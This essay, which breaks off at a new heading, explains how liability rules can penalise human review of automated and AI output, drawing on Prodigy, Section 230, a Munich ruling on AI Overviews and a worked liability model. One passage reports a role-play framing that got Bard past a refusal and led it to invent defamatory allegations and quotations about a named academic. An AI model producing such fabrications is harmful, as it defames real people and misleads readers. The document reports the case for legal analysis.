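# How Intermediary Liability Rules Can Penalize Human Oversight of Automated Systems

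## Intermediaries, publishers and human review of automated output

Intermediary liability law determines when a firm must answer for material that other people supply and the firm merely stores, carries or displays. Web hosts, search engines and social networks are intermediaries. Most large ones use software to decide what appears, since no staff could read everything that arrives, and many now also publish text that their own AI systems write. The usual remedy for these systems' mistakes is human oversight, in which a person reviews the output and can correct or stop it. Yet some liability rules leave a firm more exposed to lawsuits when a person has reviewed an item than when nobody has.

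In a hypothetical case, a user on each of two consumer-advice websites falsely claims that a magazine publisher runs subscription scams, and the publisher loses the same customers whichever site carries the post. On the first site, software scans the post for banned words, finds none and puts it online without human review. The second site's software runs the same scan but holds the post until an employee, who has several hundred more to get through that day, reads it and clicks "approve".

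A plaintiff's lawyers would probably rather sue a site where an employee reviews posts than one with no human reviewer. They can call the employee as a witness and point to a log entry that looks like the company's decision to allow the post. If the employee approved the post despite doubts, they can argue that the company knew of the problem. Against a site with no reviewer, they need a less direct argument, such as that the company should have built a better filter or that it ignored a complaint. How much this helps in court depends on the country and the kind of claim. For users' posts in the United States, it mostly does not help, because Section 230 bars most such suits whether or not anyone reviewed the post. Congress passed that statute in 1996, partly to undo a ruling against the online service Prodigy.

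### What a plaintiff has to prove

The lawyers' preference comes from rules older than computers. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law that a Yale Law Tech handout (2021) reproduces, lists four elements of defamation: a false and defamatory statement about someone, an unprivileged communication of it to a third party, fault amounting at least to negligence, and either special harm or a kind of statement that is actionable without it. When the defendant has passed on somebody else's words, the dispute is mostly about fault, and what the plaintiff must show depends on which of three roles the defendant played.

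A newspaper or book publisher is liable for a statement as if it had written it, even when it names the original author. The plaintiff need not show that anyone warned the publisher, because courts assume that publishers know what they print. However, since 1964 the US Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to prove some fault even when they sue publishers. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

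Bookshops, newsstands and libraries are distributors. To win a defamation suit against a distributor, a plaintiff must prove that it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory content. A bookseller has no general duty to examine the stock, but one who learns that a particular book is defamatory must stop selling it or share the liability. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the Supreme Court of California described the distinction between publishers and distributors as practical, because publishers ordinarily know their copy and nobody can reasonably expect a distributor to know the particulars of everything on sale. The Cato Institute's history of early suits against online services points out that a service with distributor status did better by staying ignorant, since it could then truthfully deny knowing about any given item.

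Telephone and telegraph companies are mere carriers, and they may not be liable even if they know a message is false. A plaintiff who sues a telegraph company over a customer's message must show that the customer had no privilege to send it (no legal excuse, such as a duty to report a suspicion) and that the clerk knew or had reason to know this. In *O'Brien v. Western Union* (1940), a federal appeals court noted that the company had handled more than 70,000 messages on the day in question and that its agents could not spend much time pondering each one. People handled those messages, so human contact with the words has never been enough by itself to make a company a publisher. It mattered more whether the person could be expected to judge the content.

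Laidlaw and Young, in a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, write that the common law distinguishes primary from secondary publishers by their knowledge and control. They would replace this distinction with a narrower test, under which only someone who deliberately communicates specific words, knowing what they are, is a publisher. The unattended site would not be a publisher under that test, but the staffed site might well be, because its employee read the post before releasing it. The reform could therefore widen the gap in liability between the two sites, even though it favors intermediaries in general.

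Legislatures have added safe harbours, which are statutory protections from liability that hold as long as a firm meets stated conditions, whatever role a court would otherwise have assigned to it. These conditions determine whether human review increases the firm's legal risk. Under the European Union's hosting exemption, for example, protection depends partly on the firm not knowing about the unlawful item, so a reviewer can put that protection at risk just by finding one. Protection under Section 230 does not depend on what the firm knows.

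Losing a safe harbour is expensive even for a firm that would win its case. The Cato Institute cites estimates from Engine, an organisation that supports start-ups, that getting a case dismissed at the outset typically costs $15,000 to $40,000, while evidence-gathering and trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

### Where a person can enter

"Human review" covers several jobs, and they create different legal risks. The earliest is training feedback, in which people rate sample outputs from an AI model and the developer uses the ratings to adjust it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, note that people cannot rate nearly enough text to cover everything, so developers also have models criticise their own answers against a written policy. In their example of how such training fails, Google's Bard chatbot declined to say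 what Henderson was accused of, but when the same question began with "Be a great private investigator" it produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct, including invented quotations. No rater would have seen those sentences. Raters approve of a general tendency in the model, so it is hard to argue from their ratings that the firm knew of a particular accusation.

The staffed website uses pre-approval, so nothing appears until a person approves it. This is the closest to a newspaper editor's work, and it gives a plaintiff the most direct link between the firm and the words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes this kind of control as the strongest and slowest, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume grows.

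Later review happens after an item is public, when a complaint, a random sample or an automated flag brings it to someone's attention. The reviewer did not choose to publish the item, but if they leave it up after seeing it, the firm resembles the bookseller who has learned what is in the book.

Staff may also read what users type or upload to look for threats or crimes. The legal question is then more about what the firm must do once an employee has seen signs of danger than about publication. Whether a human looked at the material can also matter legally in itself. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites reports that the US National Security Agency minimized human involvement with surveilled material, on the theory that without a human reader there was no "search" for the Constitution to restrict.

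None of this settles whether the person can change anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and describe an "approval fatigue" in which people who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more exact test. They model the human and machine together as a computation that pauses at certain points to consult the human, and they count a consultation as real only if the answer can change which outputs remain possible. The power to halt the machine does not count. Under this test, a moderator who can only accept or reject a post is doing "trivial monitoring", while one who chooses among several drafts at the end performs an "endpoint action". A writer who goes back and forth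 with a chatbot over a text is in an "involved interaction".

That scheme needs some adjustment for publishing. Refusing to print is an editor's most basic power, and a moderator who rejects a false accusation prevents the harm completely. The power to block publication is therefore real oversight, provided the reviewer has the time and understanding to use it, which is often not the case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which notes that the EU's AI Act requires a person who can override a high-risk system, not just someone present, cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed ligament ruptures from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Careful review can also fail if the correction never reaches the final version. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it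 back* describes a Florida lawyer whose uncorrected AI-generated draft reached an appeal court, although he told the court he had found and removed the fabricated authorities in it.

A nominal sign-off may be the worst arrangement for liability, because it catches few errors but leaves a record of the company approving every item. Where liability depends on actual knowledge, however, a nominal sign-off can reduce the company's exposure, because an employee who approves an item without reading it does not learn what it contains.

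### Users' content and the firm's own AI

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, described a German publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. The Munich judges refused to treat Google this way because an overview makes new assertions that appear nowhere in the pages it cites.

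The Munich judges found it enough that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, and did not require an employee to have approved the output. They also found that Google could have checked the overview against its sources. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, they found that it had failed to do so even after the publishers complained by attorney's letter, by email and through Google's own online form. The ruling is not final, and Security Management reports that Google intends to appeal. Still, Vetrugno counts decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support a similar conclusion under different branches of German law.

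The effect of human review on a firm's liability depends largely on who wrote the content. When an automated system passes content written by users, the dispute is over the firm's role and its safe harbour, and human review can change both. When the firm's own AI writes the text, there may be no other author to sue, and a court may treat the firm as the speaker whether or not anyone read the output first.

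American law is less settled on this. Justice Gorsuch and two senators who drafted Section 230 have suggested that it does not cover generative AI, according to Henderson and colleagues, who think the answer may depend on how a developer designs the system. Even without that protection, a plaintiff must prove fault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost a bid to escape the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by its AI tools. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice as "sensational". Plaintiffs need unusual theories because software, unlike an employee who reads and approves a statement, has no state of mind in the ordinary legal sense.

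### The claim as a chain

The claim that liability rules penalise human oversight has three links:

1. When a person reviews an item, the firm's legal status, its knowledge or its state of mind changes.
2. That change raises the firm's expected liability: roughly, the chance of a suit multiplied by what the suit would cost, added up over everything the firm publishes.
3. The firm therefore reviews less, or arranges review so that nobody sees individual items.

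In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which the Supreme Court of California quotes at length, a US appeals court considered what would happen if online services became liable on notice. It reasoned that any effort to screen posts would "lead to notice of potentially defamatory material more frequently" and so strengthen the case against the service, which would then likely stop policing itself. This was a prediction, as the case ended on the pleadings, before either side had to offer evidence of how services behave.

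Human review does not change a website's liability if a statute protects both the website with a reviewer and the one without, or if a court would hold both liable, as the Munich judges held Google. A firm also gains little by not reviewing its output if courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Even if human review increases a firm's exposure per item, it may not increase its total exposure, because reviewers also remove bad items. If they catch nine false accusations in ten, the firm faces a tenth as many potential plaintiffs, each with a somewhat better case. A record of careful review may also help the firm rebut a charge of negligence. A human can sometimes take the blame, too. Crootof and colleagues observe that a physician who follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, which gives developers a reason to keep a physician involved whether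 or not the physician's oversight is effective. An employed moderator protects a firm much less, since employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work.

The behavioural link, from liability rules to less human review, is the hardest to establish because cost also gives firms an obvious reason to cut review. Users were uploading over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute in early 2020, and automated flagging accounted for about 5.7 million of the 6.1 million videos it removed that quarter. Crootof and colleagues attribute this reliance on machines to cost. They also cite a claim that YouTube automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would raise expectations of a proper fair-use analysis (whether the law permits the copying without a licence), so the same company illustrates both explanations. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight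 Harder* adds that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer, which would reduce review even under a neutral liability rule. A decline in human review is therefore weak evidence that liability rules caused it. Better evidence would come from firms whose legal exposure changed while their costs stayed about the same. If those firms went on reviewing as before, the argument would fail at this link.

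## When review raises a firm's expected liability: a worked model

Human review reduces the number of people who could sue a firm, but it may strengthen the case of each person who still can. A short calculation shows when review raises the firm's expected liability overall.

Suppose a firm releases N outputs in a year, which may be users' posts or text from its own AI. A share p of them is harmful, and each harmful output that reaches the public costs somebody H dollars. The firm can pay people c dollars per output to review every output before release, and they stop a share d of the harmful ones.

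The model represents the law with two probabilities. If a harmful output gets through, the firm pays for the loss with probability q0 if nobody reviewed the output, and q1 if a reviewer looked at it and let it through. These probabilities account for every step between the harm and the payment, since the victim has to notice, sue, prove whatever the law requires, and win or settle. For simplicity, a firm that pays at all pays exactly H.

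The firm's expected liability is then:

- without review: N × p × q0 × H
- with review: N × p × (1 − d) × q1 × H

Review also costs N × c in wages. Leaving wages aside for now, review raises liability when the second expression is larger than the first. N, p and H appear in both and cancel, which leaves (1 − d) × q1 > q0, or:

q1 / q0 > 1 / (1 − d)

The break-even point therefore depends only on the share of harmful items the reviewers catch. If they catch half, review raises the firm's expected liability when it more than doubles the chance of paying for a missed item. That chance has to rise more than fivefold if they catch 80%, and more than tenfold if they catch 90%. If the reviewers approve everything, any increase in the chance of paying raises the firm's expected liability.

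### An illustrative example

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. A website publishes a million posts a year (N = 1,000,000), of which 0.1% are harmful, and each harmful post causes a loss of $10,000. Reviewers catch 80% of the harmful posts they review. The website pays for the losses from 2% of the harmful posts that nobody reviewed and from 20% of those that a reviewer let through.

Without review, 1,000 harmful posts appear and cause $10 million of harm. The website pays for 20 of them, or $200,000. With review, only 200 harmful posts appear and cause $2 million of harm, but the website pays for 40 of them, or $400,000. Review prevents $8 million of harm and doubles the website's liability. The break-even value of q1 is 10%, which is 2% divided by the one-fifth of harmful posts that still appear.

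Reviewers' wages add to the loss. Reviewing saves the firm money only if c is less than p × H × [q0 − (1 − d) × q1]. In the example, the right-hand side is minus 20 cents, so reviewing would lose the website money even if the reviewers worked for free. The table gives the results for other values of q0 and q1.

| Situation | q0 | q1 | Liability without review | Liability with review | Saving per post, before wages |
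|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review makes suits easier to win | 2% | 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 | −$0.20 |
| Review makes no difference, few victims recover | 2% | 2% | $200,000 | $40,000 | $0.16 |
| Uniform strict liability, every victim recovers | 100% | 100% | $10 million | $2 million | $8.00 |
| Complete immunity | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When q0 and q1 are equal, review can no longer raise liability, because the website pays at the same rate for fewer harmful posts. But the website may still have little reason to review. In this example, review prevents $8 million of harm across a million posts, so it is worth $8 per post to the public. The website saves the full $8 only if it pays for every harm. If it pays for 2% of harms, review saves it 16 cents per post, which probably would not cover a moderator's time.

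The assumption that reviewers catch 80% may also be generous. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, point out that AI systems often produce too much for people to check every result, so reviewers have to work from samples, and the worst results may be too rare to appear in them. At the example's harm rate, a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain no harmful posts about 37% of the time. Kretschmer and colleagues add that oversight may work well only when experts do it, which would also make c high.

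### How liability rules set the two probabilities

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or knew anything. The victim therefore does not need a record of a reviewer's approval, so q0 and q1 should be about equal. Both will usually be below 100%, because many victims never sue.

Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so the effect of review depends on whether courts think a reasonable firm would have reviewed. American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, which treats a precaution as required if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. In the example, review prevents p × d × H = $8 of harm per post. A court applying the formula would find the website negligent for not reviewing if review would have cost less than that, which raises q0. The negligence standard also lowers q1, because a website that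 reviewed carefully has met the standard even if it missed something.

If courts do not expect review, a negligence rule can instead raise the liability of a firm that reviews. The unattended website has done nothing wrong by leaving posts unread, but the staffed website may be liable if a moderator carelessly approves an obvious falsehood. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, note that the injured person has to prove the lack of care. A moderator's log may help them prove it.

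Knowledge-based liability, such as a bookseller's, is the most likely to create a large gap. Until someone complains, a firm with no reviewers usually knows nothing about a particular post, so q0 is close to zero. (Courts can raise q0 by treating willful blindness as knowledge.) A reviewer who recognises a harmful post and approves it anyway gives the firm that knowledge.

But most of the posts that reviewers miss are probably ones they did not recognise as harmful, and actual knowledge means knowing that a specific item is unlawful. Suppose the website in the example always pays when the plaintiff can prove that the reviewer knew, and otherwise pays 2% of the time as before. Review then raises liability if plaintiffs can prove knowledge for more than about 8% of the missed posts, or roughly 16 out of 200. They could easily do so under a rule that counts mere exposure to a post as knowledge,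 but might not be able to under a strict requirement of actual knowledge.

Complaints also narrow the gap, since a firm that receives one may know about the post whether or not it employs reviewers. *An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) describes what happens if complaining is too easy. Victims can send notices without checking whether the material is harmful. If they send one about everything, the notices no longer help the platform find harmful items but still put it on notice of every item, so liability on notice becomes strict liability in practice.

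### Companies that police their own employees

A version of this problem arises in corporate criminal law. American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employees disobey instructions. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) shows mathematically that this strict liability can discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing, because the search produces evidence against the company.

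Arlen and Kraakman developed the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They use "policing" for measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, that make the authorities more likely to punish a wrong. Policing deters wrongs because employees who expect to get caught commit fewer of them. But it also helps the authorities detect more of the wrongs that employees still commit, and the company pays for those. Arlen and Kraakman call this the "liability enhancement effect."

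In their example, five employees of an unmonitored company each commit a wrong, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine, F. If the company monitors, only three employees commit the wrong, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. In the website model's terms, monitoring eliminates 40% of the wrongs, which gives a break-even ratio of 1.67, but the probability of paying for each remaining wrong rises by a factor of 2.5.

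A larger fine does not help, because the company expects to pay 1.5 times as much with monitoring whatever the fine is. Larger damages do not help in the website example either. If H doubled, the extra liability from reviewing would rise from $200,000 to $400,000.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate the risk with brokerages that record their traders' phone calls. The government used the investment firm Princeton Newport's own trading records to work out that an employee might have traded illegally. It later obtained evidence against the firm from documents and taped calls.

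Strict liability causes the problem here but solves it in the website example because employees hide their crimes, whereas defamatory posts are public. Monitoring employees affects whether anyone finds out about a crime, but the victim of a defamatory post can usually find it without a moderator's help. Reviewing public posts mainly makes it easier to prove knowledge or fault, which victims don't need to prove under strict liability. So strict liability removes the penalty on review only if victims are about as likely to discover and prove the harm without review. That may not be true in private chatbot conversations, where the harm might be discovered because of the firm's own review.

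Arlen and Kraakman show that a company may monitor too little even when monitoring reduces its liability. In a second version of their example, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the probability of detection from one in five to one in three. The company's expected fines fall by a third of the fine for one detected wrong. Suppose that fine is three times the harm from one wrong, so that the expected fine per wrong equals the harm when the company monitors. The company then saves an amount equal to the harm from one wrong, even though monitoring has prevented three. A higher fine could close this gap, but it would also make the company cut back too far on useful business and spend too much on other precautions.

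They also find that a company under strict liability has a reason to announce that it monitors employees and then not do so. If employees believe the announcement, only three commit the wrong. Without monitoring, the authorities still detect only one in five wrongs, and the company expects to pay just 0.6F. Employees who understand this will not believe the announcement, so it deters nobody. A website whose users believe that moderators read everything is similarly tempted to save on moderators' wages.

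One remedy is duty-based liability, under which a company that polices properly is not liable for the wrongs it misses. In the website model, that sets q1 to zero for a firm that reviews properly. But courts then have to decide what proper policing is, and companies that escape liability do too much of the activity that causes the harm, because they no longer bear its full cost. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixture in most cases, with a high penalty for companies that fail to police and a lower but still substantial penalty for companies that do. They are sceptical of keeping the penalty unchanged and only barring the authorities from using the company's findings against it, because companies would be unlikely to trust officials to ignore what they had learned.

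### Economic models of platform monitoring

Grimmelmann and Zhang apply this kind of reasoning to online platforms. In their model, a platform sees only the probability that each item is harmful. It can leave the item up, take it down, or pay to investigate and learn for certain whether it is harmful. Investigation is worthwhile only for doubtful items, because the platform gains nothing by paying to check an item it would leave up or remove anyway.

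To illustrate their formulas, suppose that checking an item costs $1, a harmful item causes $100 of harm, and each item is worth $5 to society but only $2 to the platform. Checking is worthwhile for society when an item has between about a 1% and an 80% chance of being harmful. A platform under strict liability would remove items above 50% without checking them, because it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. The main drawback of using strict liability to remove the penalty on review is that the platform deletes more lawful material.

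Grimmelmann and Zhang also model the moderator's dilemma, using the ruling against Prodigy. They interpret the ruling as making a platform strictly liable for whatever it leaves up if it removes anything, but not liable if it carries everything. With the parameter values they chose, the platform does better by not moderating, and society is much worse off. The result depends on those values, because a platform that lost enough money from carrying the worst material would moderate and accept the liability.

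Investigations in their model never miss anything, so the platform is liable only for items it did not investigate. In the website example, suppose the website reviews a random tenth of its posts, and a court therefore applies the 20% probability to every post. Reviewers stop 80 harmful posts and 920 get through. The website expects to pay $1.84 million, compared with $400,000 if it reviews everything and $200,000 if it reviews nothing. Partial review costs the website the most, although it prevents $800,000 of harm. If the higher probability applied only to reviewed posts, the website would expect to pay $220,000, so most of the added liability comes from applying that probability to unreviewed posts.

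Other economists have asked whether liability makes platforms monitor more in general. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects users with businesses, some of them harmful, and can pay for audits to find and block the harmful ones. There is no need to hold the platform liable if those businesses can pay for all the harm they cause. Otherwise, making the platform pay for some of the remaining harm gives it a reason to audit.

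In Hua and Spier's model, the platform pays the same damages per harm however hard it audited, so q0 and q1 are equal by assumption. Their result supports the claim that liability can encourage monitoring when it does not depend on monitoring, but does not cover cases where liability depends on monitoring. Unlike in the website model, the platform loses a fee when it blocks a harmful business, so it gains from blocking one only if the damages it expects to pay exceed that fee. They find that the best level of liability may be below the full uncompensated harm, because too much liability can lead to excessive auditing.

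Low liability for unreviewed material may also affect which platforms succeed. In a model of copyright safe harbours, Beard, Ford and Stern (2018) find that minimal liability helps platforms with infringing material at the expense of responsible ones. Buiten and colleagues, as reported by Lefouili and Madio, address the effect of review more directly. They argue that the lack of a Good Samaritan rule in the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave platforms a perverse incentive not to monitor.

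### What the model leaves out

The website model counts only damages and wages, but firms have other reasons to review. Review adds 20 cents per post to expected liability, so the website will still review if doing so earns more from users or advertisers than 20 cents per post plus wages. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) show in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* that a platform can use moderation to attract users and make the service more valuable to them. The incentive depends on the business model, because a platform that sells subscriptions benefits from better moderation technology, while one that sells advertising does not necessarily benefit.

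Regulators can also change the calculation by fining a firm for inadequate review even if no victim sues. Insurance may weaken the effect if the insurer pays the damages and charges the same premium with or without reviewers. An insurer that examined moderation practices might instead charge more for a damaging log, or less for a low rate of harm. The model also ignores legal defence costs. Engine estimates that an early dismissal costs at least $15,000, which is more than the $10,000 at stake in each case here, so review could save money just by reducing the number of suits, even if plaintiffs won a larger share of the rest.

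Finally, reviewers block some lawful material by mistake. If they rejected 1% of the lawful posts in the example, they would block 9,990 of them while stopping 800 harmful ones. These mistakes would cancel out the $8 million of prevented harm if each blocked lawful post were worth about $800 to its author and readers. If a harmful post caused a loss of $100 instead of $10,000, the break-even value would be only about $8. The firm would bear little of the loss from blocking lawful posts, since most of a post's value goes to the people who write and read it.

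## Publisher status: from Prodigy to Section 230

The worked example's jump from a 2% to a 20% chance of paying was invented, but for a few months in 1995 and 1996, American online services had reason to fear a real rule of that kind because of two New York libel cases. CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, won its case. In the other case, a judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it moderated its message boards.

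### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold access to an "electronic library" with more than 150 discussion forums. One of them, the Journalism Forum, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville. CompuServe had hired a separate company to "manage, review, create, delete, edit and otherwise control" the forum. That company dealt with the newsletter's publisher, who had no contract with CompuServe and uploaded each issue straight to subscribers. In April 1990, Rumorville allegedly called a rival service a "new start-up scam" and claimed that the rival founder's last employer had "bounced" him.

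The rival sued CompuServe for libel. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for an internet law course, includes an edited version of the decision, *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). The federal judge found that CompuServe had no more editorial control over the newsletter than a library or newsstand has over its stock, and that checking every publication was no more feasible for CompuServe than for them. CompuServe was therefore a distributor, and the plaintiffs lost without a trial because they had no evidence that it knew or had reason to know of the statements. The judge relied on an earlier case about a bookseller, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that shops would have little to sell if they could stock only what their owners had inspected.

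The person with the power to edit the Journalism Forum worked for another company, and CompuServe had no chance to see an issue before readers did.

Prodigy was a joint venture of IBM and Sears with at least two million subscribers. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud in a share offering. Computer underground Digest (1995), an electronic newsletter that circulated the opinion within days, gives the evidence the plaintiffs used to show that Prodigy was a publisher:

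- newspaper articles in which a Prodigy manager compared the service to a responsible newspaper
- content guidelines warning users that Prodigy would remove notes in "bad taste" once someone brought them to its attention
- software that scanned every message for offensive language before it appeared
- "Board Leaders", who enforced the guidelines and could remove a note with an "emergency delete function"

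Prodigy replied that it had long since stopped reading every message before posting it, and that 60,000 messages a day made this infeasible. At 30 seconds each, 60,000 messages take 500 hours to read, which is a day's work for about 63 people. IBM and Sears could perhaps have paid for that. But a moderator cannot find out in 30 seconds whether a share offering was fraudulent, and deleting every such accusation would remove true ones too. (Porush pleaded guilty to securities fraud and money laundering in 1999.)

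In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court despite its name, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. He reasoned that newspapers exercise editorial control by choosing what to print and take on greater liability as a result. Prodigy also made decisions about content when it deleted notes for offensiveness and bad taste, so he found that it had editorial control too, even though that control was incomplete and Prodigy sometimes used it only after a complaint.

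Ain did not find that anyone at Prodigy had read the posts about Stratton Oakmont. He based the ruling on Prodigy's general practice, counting "technology and manpower" together. The ruling therefore penalized moderation of any kind, and Prodigy could not have relied on dismissing the Board Leaders and keeping the software to avoid liability.

Human moderators did create a further problem. Ain ruled that Charles Epstein, the Board Leader for Money Talk, was Prodigy's agent, although under his contract he was not an agent and was responsible for any claims. Ain based the ruling on how much control Prodigy kept over Epstein, who had to post at least 120 notes a month, file monthly reports and enforce the guidelines. A firm that directs its moderators closely, as it must to get consistent decisions, will find it hard to deny that they are its agents.

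Ain also compared Prodigy with some local television stations that apple growers had sued over a critical CBS report. The stations had a contractual right to cut the programme, three hours to do so, and a history of occasionally censoring other network shows. They had left this one alone, and another court had refused to treat them as responsible for it, a decision Ain agreed with. A firm could thus have the power to review content and still avoid liability, provided it did not use that power.

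The MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that before Prodigy could be held liable as a publisher, a trial would still have to determine whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care. The ruling was therefore milder than the strict liability that Grimmelmann and Zhang assume in their model of the case. The parties settled before trial.

### The dilemma

The two cases gave a service three options. It could review nothing and be treated as a distributor, like CompuServe. It could remove some posts and risk becoming the publisher of all the others. Or it could try to remove everything risky, in which case it would still be a publisher, but of far fewer harmful posts, and would spend heavily on wages and delete many lawful posts by mistake. Partial review, which is what most services can afford, was the worst option for liability, as it was in the website example when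 the court applied the higher probability to unreviewed posts.

Ain anticipated this objection and answered that users would pay for moderation. Prodigy had presumably moderated to attract families, and if families valued this enough, the income would cover the extra legal risk. That may be right for a subscription service with a premium brand, but not for a small forum whose users pay nothing. Even Prodigy's extra income from moderation had no particular relation to the damages a libelled brokerage might claim.

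*Stratton Oakmont* was one trial judge's ruling and did not bind courts elsewhere. New York's highest court was more lenient in *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999). It held under ordinary defamation law that Prodigy was not the publisher of abusive messages sent in a boy's name. The court thought that removing vulgar language from some messages would not make Prodigy responsible for the millions of others. The common law might therefore have resolved the dilemma without a statute, though only after several years of uncertainty. Congress acted before anyone could observe whether services would stop moderating.

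### What Section 230 blocks

Section 230 has two main protections. Under the first, subsection (c)(1), nobody may treat a provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This blocks suits over what a service leaves up, such as a defamation claim over a user's post. Courts have generally applied it to distributor liability as well, so a service is protected even after it learns from a complaint or a reviewer what the post contains.

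Subsection (c)(2) blocks liability for voluntary, good-faith action to restrict material that a service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material. It also blocks liability for giving other people the tools to block such material. The typical plaintiff is a user who objects to the removal of a post.

The heading over both provisions refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking, but (c)(2) would not have helped Prodigy, because Stratton Oakmont sued over posts that had stayed up. Subsection (c)(1) removes the penalty for incomplete review, so a moderator can delete 50 posts and miss the 51st without making the service liable for it. This is roughly the case of complete immunity in the website model, where a service has only its own commercial reasons to moderate.

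Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal law, certain sex-trafficking claims or copyright claims. Under copyright law, a service can still lose its safe harbour because a reviewer approved the material. Whether Section 230 covers text that a firm's own AI writes is unsettled. For users' posts, the main uncertainty is how much a reviewer can do to a post before it no longer counts as information from somebody else.

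### When a reviewer becomes an author

Ton Cremers was head of security at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam and ran an email newsletter about stolen art in his spare time. In 1999 a handyman named Robert Smith wrote to him about Ellen Batzel, a lawyer in North Carolina. Smith said she had boasted of descending from a prominent Nazi and had old European paintings on her walls, which he believed were looted. Cremers made minor changes to the wording and sent the message to hundreds of museum officials, insurance investigators and police. Batzel denied all of it and sued, saying she had lost clients.

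Cremers read each message himself, rejecting some and releasing others, as a pre-approving moderator does. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this did not make him the author. Section 230 does not protect anyone who helps with the "creation or development" of the information, but the majority held that development means something more substantial than choosing a message and lightly editing it.

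Judge Ronald Gould, dissenting in *Batzel v. Smith*, would have protected people who screen out offensive material but not those who actively select what to publish. He wrote that the majority's reading would protect many people "who intentionally spread vicious falsehoods on the Internet". The majority replied that screening out and selecting are the same activity, since someone who rejects 90 messages out of 100 has also selected ten. It saw no reason to treat screening before publication worse than removal afterwards, since a parent would rather that offensive material never appeared. This part of the decision matters most for human oversight because it gives pre-approval the same protection as later review.

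Section 230 covers only material that someone "provided" for use online, and Smith said he had never meant his email for publication. The majority therefore held that Cremers was protected only if a reasonable person in his position would have thought the message was for publication, and sent the case back for the trial court to examine this. The problem rarely arises for a website that publishes every submission through a form labelled "post", but it does when a person picks out something interesting from an inbox.

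The Ninth Circuit tried to define the boundary more precisely in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). The defendant's website matched people with spare rooms to people who needed them. Before using it, subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and choose their preferences on the same points from menus. Two housing groups sued, alleging unlawful discrimination.

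The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions, which the company had written, or the profiles and search results built on the compulsory answers. It held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". But the company kept its protection for a comment box in which subscribers could write whatever they liked.

The opinion applies this test to editing with an example that seems to come from Cremers's case. An editor who corrects spelling, cuts obscenities or trims a post for length is protected even if the post is defamatory. But an editor who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork is not protected, because the edit created the libel.

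This means a moderator at the consumer-advice website can safely approve a false post about subscription scams or fix its grammar, but cannot safely change "I think they overcharged me" to "they defraud their customers". If the moderator adds a note saying "we have checked this and it is true", the note is the website's own statement. Other edits are doubtful, such as cutting a qualification to save space or writing a headline that sharpens an accusation. A cautious firm will therefore tell its moderators to accept or reject posts and leave the wording alone, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. Even under Section 230, then, more thorough review carries somewhat more legal risk.

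A service that loses Section 230 protection can still win its case, because the loss means only that a court will consider the claim itself. The roommate service won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws did not apply to people choosing whom to share a home with. By then the litigation had gone on for years.

### Recommendation as the platform's own speech

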